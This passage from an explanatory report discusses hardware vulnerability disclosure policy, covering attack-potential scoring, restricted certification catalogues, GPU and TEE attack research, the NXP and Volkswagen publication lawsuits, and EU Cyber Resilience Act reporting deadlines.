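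The attack-potential score gives a rough idea of how much the omitted details would help an attacker. Before the firmware fix, the attack scored 15 points for finding it and 9 for repeating it. Someone with complete instructions would only have to repeat it. If the advisory alone saved an attacker two of the seven weeks, finding the attack would still take more than a month, so the time score for that stage would not change.

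### What does a S.A.F.E. short report reveal?

S.A.F.E. reviews similarly produce a confidential report for the maker and a short one that the maker may publish. According to Kondziela and colleagues, the reviewers test again after the maker has worked on the problems, then update the confidential report. The short report covers one combination of product and firmware.

The project's short report format lists the device, the firmware version, a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware, the reviewer and the scope of the review. It also includes a brief description and a CVSS score for each open issue. A customer can in principle compare the fingerprint with the one in the server's attestation to confirm that the machine runs the firmware that the reviewers saw.

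A short report on the hypothetical board would list the power leak as unrepaired but leave out recordings and settings. If the maker had repaired every fault, the list would be empty, and readers could not tell whether the reviewers had found thirty faults or none.

### Why do certification laboratories restrict their catalogues?

ENISA's public documents explain how to score an attack under Common Criteria. The detailed descriptions of attack methods are in a separate restricted-circulation document maintained by JHAS, a group that includes laboratories, certification bodies and companies that make or issue smartcards.

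The restriction helps protect bank cards and passports, which stay in use for years and contain chips that a software update can't replace. A catalogue that explained how to defeat those chips would save attackers most of the work of finding a method. Laboratories and chipmakers can also share unpublished results with the group more freely if they know that outsiders won't see them.

This secrecy hurts people outside the group. Accelerator makers don't necessarily take part in smartcard certification, and independent researchers may spend months rediscovering a method that several laboratories already use. Bittner and colleagues complain that simple voltage faults still worked on NVIDIA's chip some 20 years after smartcard makers had hardened their products against them. But researchers had described voltage faults publicly for most of that time, so secrecy can't be the main explanation.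 NVIDIA's engineers needed a reason to treat the published attacks as relevant to their own product.

A more open catalogue could list each class of attack, the kind of product it has affected and the evidence that a defence worked. The procedures for carrying out the attacks would stay in the restricted version, but newcomers would at least know what to test for.

### Should researchers publish everything?

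Replication is the strongest reason to publish in full. Other teams can check a claim only if they know how the original team tested it, and they may show that the attack is easier or harder than it looked. GPUThor, for example, caused thousands of times as many errors as GPUHammer had on the same model of card thirteen months earlier. The Toronto researchers had warned in 2025 that a stronger attack might overwhelm error correction, and GPUThor confirmed this.

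The same history also supports restricting publication, because each paper gave attackers a better starting point and the vulnerable cards are still in use. Publication probably helped defenders more than attackers, because NVIDIA's advice would otherwise have kept relying too heavily on error correction. That is a judgement, since nobody knows how many attackers read the papers.

Publication is also supposed to put pressure on makers. It had little visible effect on Intel and AMD, which kept their position through three interposer attacks, but it had more effect on their customers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, report that TEE users seem to have moved since then towards checking a machine's location. A private report to Intel would probably not have achieved this.

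Researchers also need some reward. Google paid the GPUBreach team $600, which would barely pay one of its seven members for a few days' work. The paper later won an award at a leading security conference, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. If researchers could not publish, many would choose another subject, and hardware makers would receive fewer private reports.

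People who favour restriction usually accept that the public should know about a fault, but they object to releasing a working tool, because it helps an unskilled attacker much more than it helps a customer. This objection is weaker for Battering RAM than for most attacks, since other laboratories needed the interposer's design to test whether newer processors were safe. It is stronger for a program that takes over a shared graphics card, because an attacker could run it the day it was released.

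### Two attempts to stop publication

In 2008, the chipmaker NXP asked a Dutch court to stop Radboud University from publishing an analysis of the MIFARE Classic, a chip used in building passes and transport cards, including London's Oyster card. The researchers had worked out the chip's secret cipher and found ways to copy cards. They told NXP in March and planned to publish in October, but NXP argued that its customers needed longer to replace their systems.

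In *NXP v. Radboud University*, the court in Arnhem refused to block the university's paper describing a flaw in an NXP chip. The court gave great weight to scientific freedom of expression, and reasoned that any damage would come from NXP selling a flawed chip rather than from the university describing the flaw. The paper appeared as planned.

The result fits the case for publication quite well. Another group had already presented part of the cipher in public, so secrecy was failing, and organisations that relied on the cards needed to know to add other checks. But NXP was right that those organisations could not replace millions of cards in seven months. The court could assign responsibility for the flaw, but its ruling did not protect buildings whose passes could now be copied.

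Volkswagen had more success blocking publication in England. Flavio Garcia, who had worked on the MIFARE paper and was by then at the University of Birmingham, had analysed Megamos Crypto with two colleagues at Radboud. The system stops a car from starting without the right key. The researchers told the chip's maker in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013, but Volkswagen didn't hear about the work until May 2013.

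In *Volkswagen v. Garcia* (2013), the High Court temporarily prohibited the researchers from publishing the secret algorithm. The judge recognised the value of academic speech but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. He was also influenced by how the researchers had obtained the algorithm. They had extracted it from a commercial programming tool, and he thought Volkswagen had a good chance of proving that the tool's makers had acquired it improperly. Volkswagen was willing to accept a paper without the algorithm, but the researchers refused to publish one. The paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed.

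Removing one sentence from the paper seems a much better compromise than delaying its publication for two years. During that time, car owners had no detailed public warning, while criminals could still buy the tool. But an attacker with the full paper would not have needed to take the tool apart, and Volkswagen could not quickly change the chips in cars already on the road. Nobody has shown how many thefts the injunction prevented, if any.

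Both rulings were preliminary and neither binds courts in other countries, but they suggest two precautions for hardware testers. Testers should tell the companies that build a chip into their products, as well as the chip's maker, because those companies may have the most to lose. They should also record where their information came from. Bittner and colleagues relied partly on leaked NVIDIA source code, which might have hurt their position if NVIDIA had gone to an English court instead of reproducing the attack. A team that agrees on publication rules before testing, as Lucid promises to do, is much less likely to end up in court.

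### What must makers now report in the EU?

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected hardware and software to report vulnerabilities that someone is actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The duty also covers products they sold before that date. Makers report through a single platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA.

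| Deadline | What the maker must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the problem | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | The nature of the problem, and any measures taken or available to users |
| 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | A final report on an exploited vulnerability |
| One month after the 72-hour report | A final report on a severe incident |

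A maker that learns of an exploited vulnerability at noon on Monday must send the early warning by noon on Tuesday. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A researcher's private report does not by itself trigger the Act's mandatory reporting deadline. The Act defines active exploitation as requiring reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. A university team that attacks its own server is not malicious and has the owner's permission. The maker may still report the finding voluntarily. The receiving authority can also delay passing on a mandatory report for security reasons, such as an ongoing coordinated disclosure.

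The 14-day deadline may be hard to apply to a fault that nobody can fix. The 14 days begin when a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, so advice to switch on a protective setting would probably start them, even though the fault remained. If there were no such measure, the early warning and the 72-hour report would still be due.

The definition doesn't clearly cover a dishonest operator who uses an interposer to steal a customer's weights from his own server. He is the "system owner", so the owner has arguably given permission. A court might decide that the relevant system is the customer's virtual machine, but the wording is ambiguous. The duty to inform users has a similar gap. The maker knows who bought the board but may not know who rents it, so it could send a warning about the theft to the operator instead of the customer.

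From 11 December 2027, the Act will also require makers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reports and publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed. In justified cases, they may delay publishing this information until users have had a chance to install the fix.
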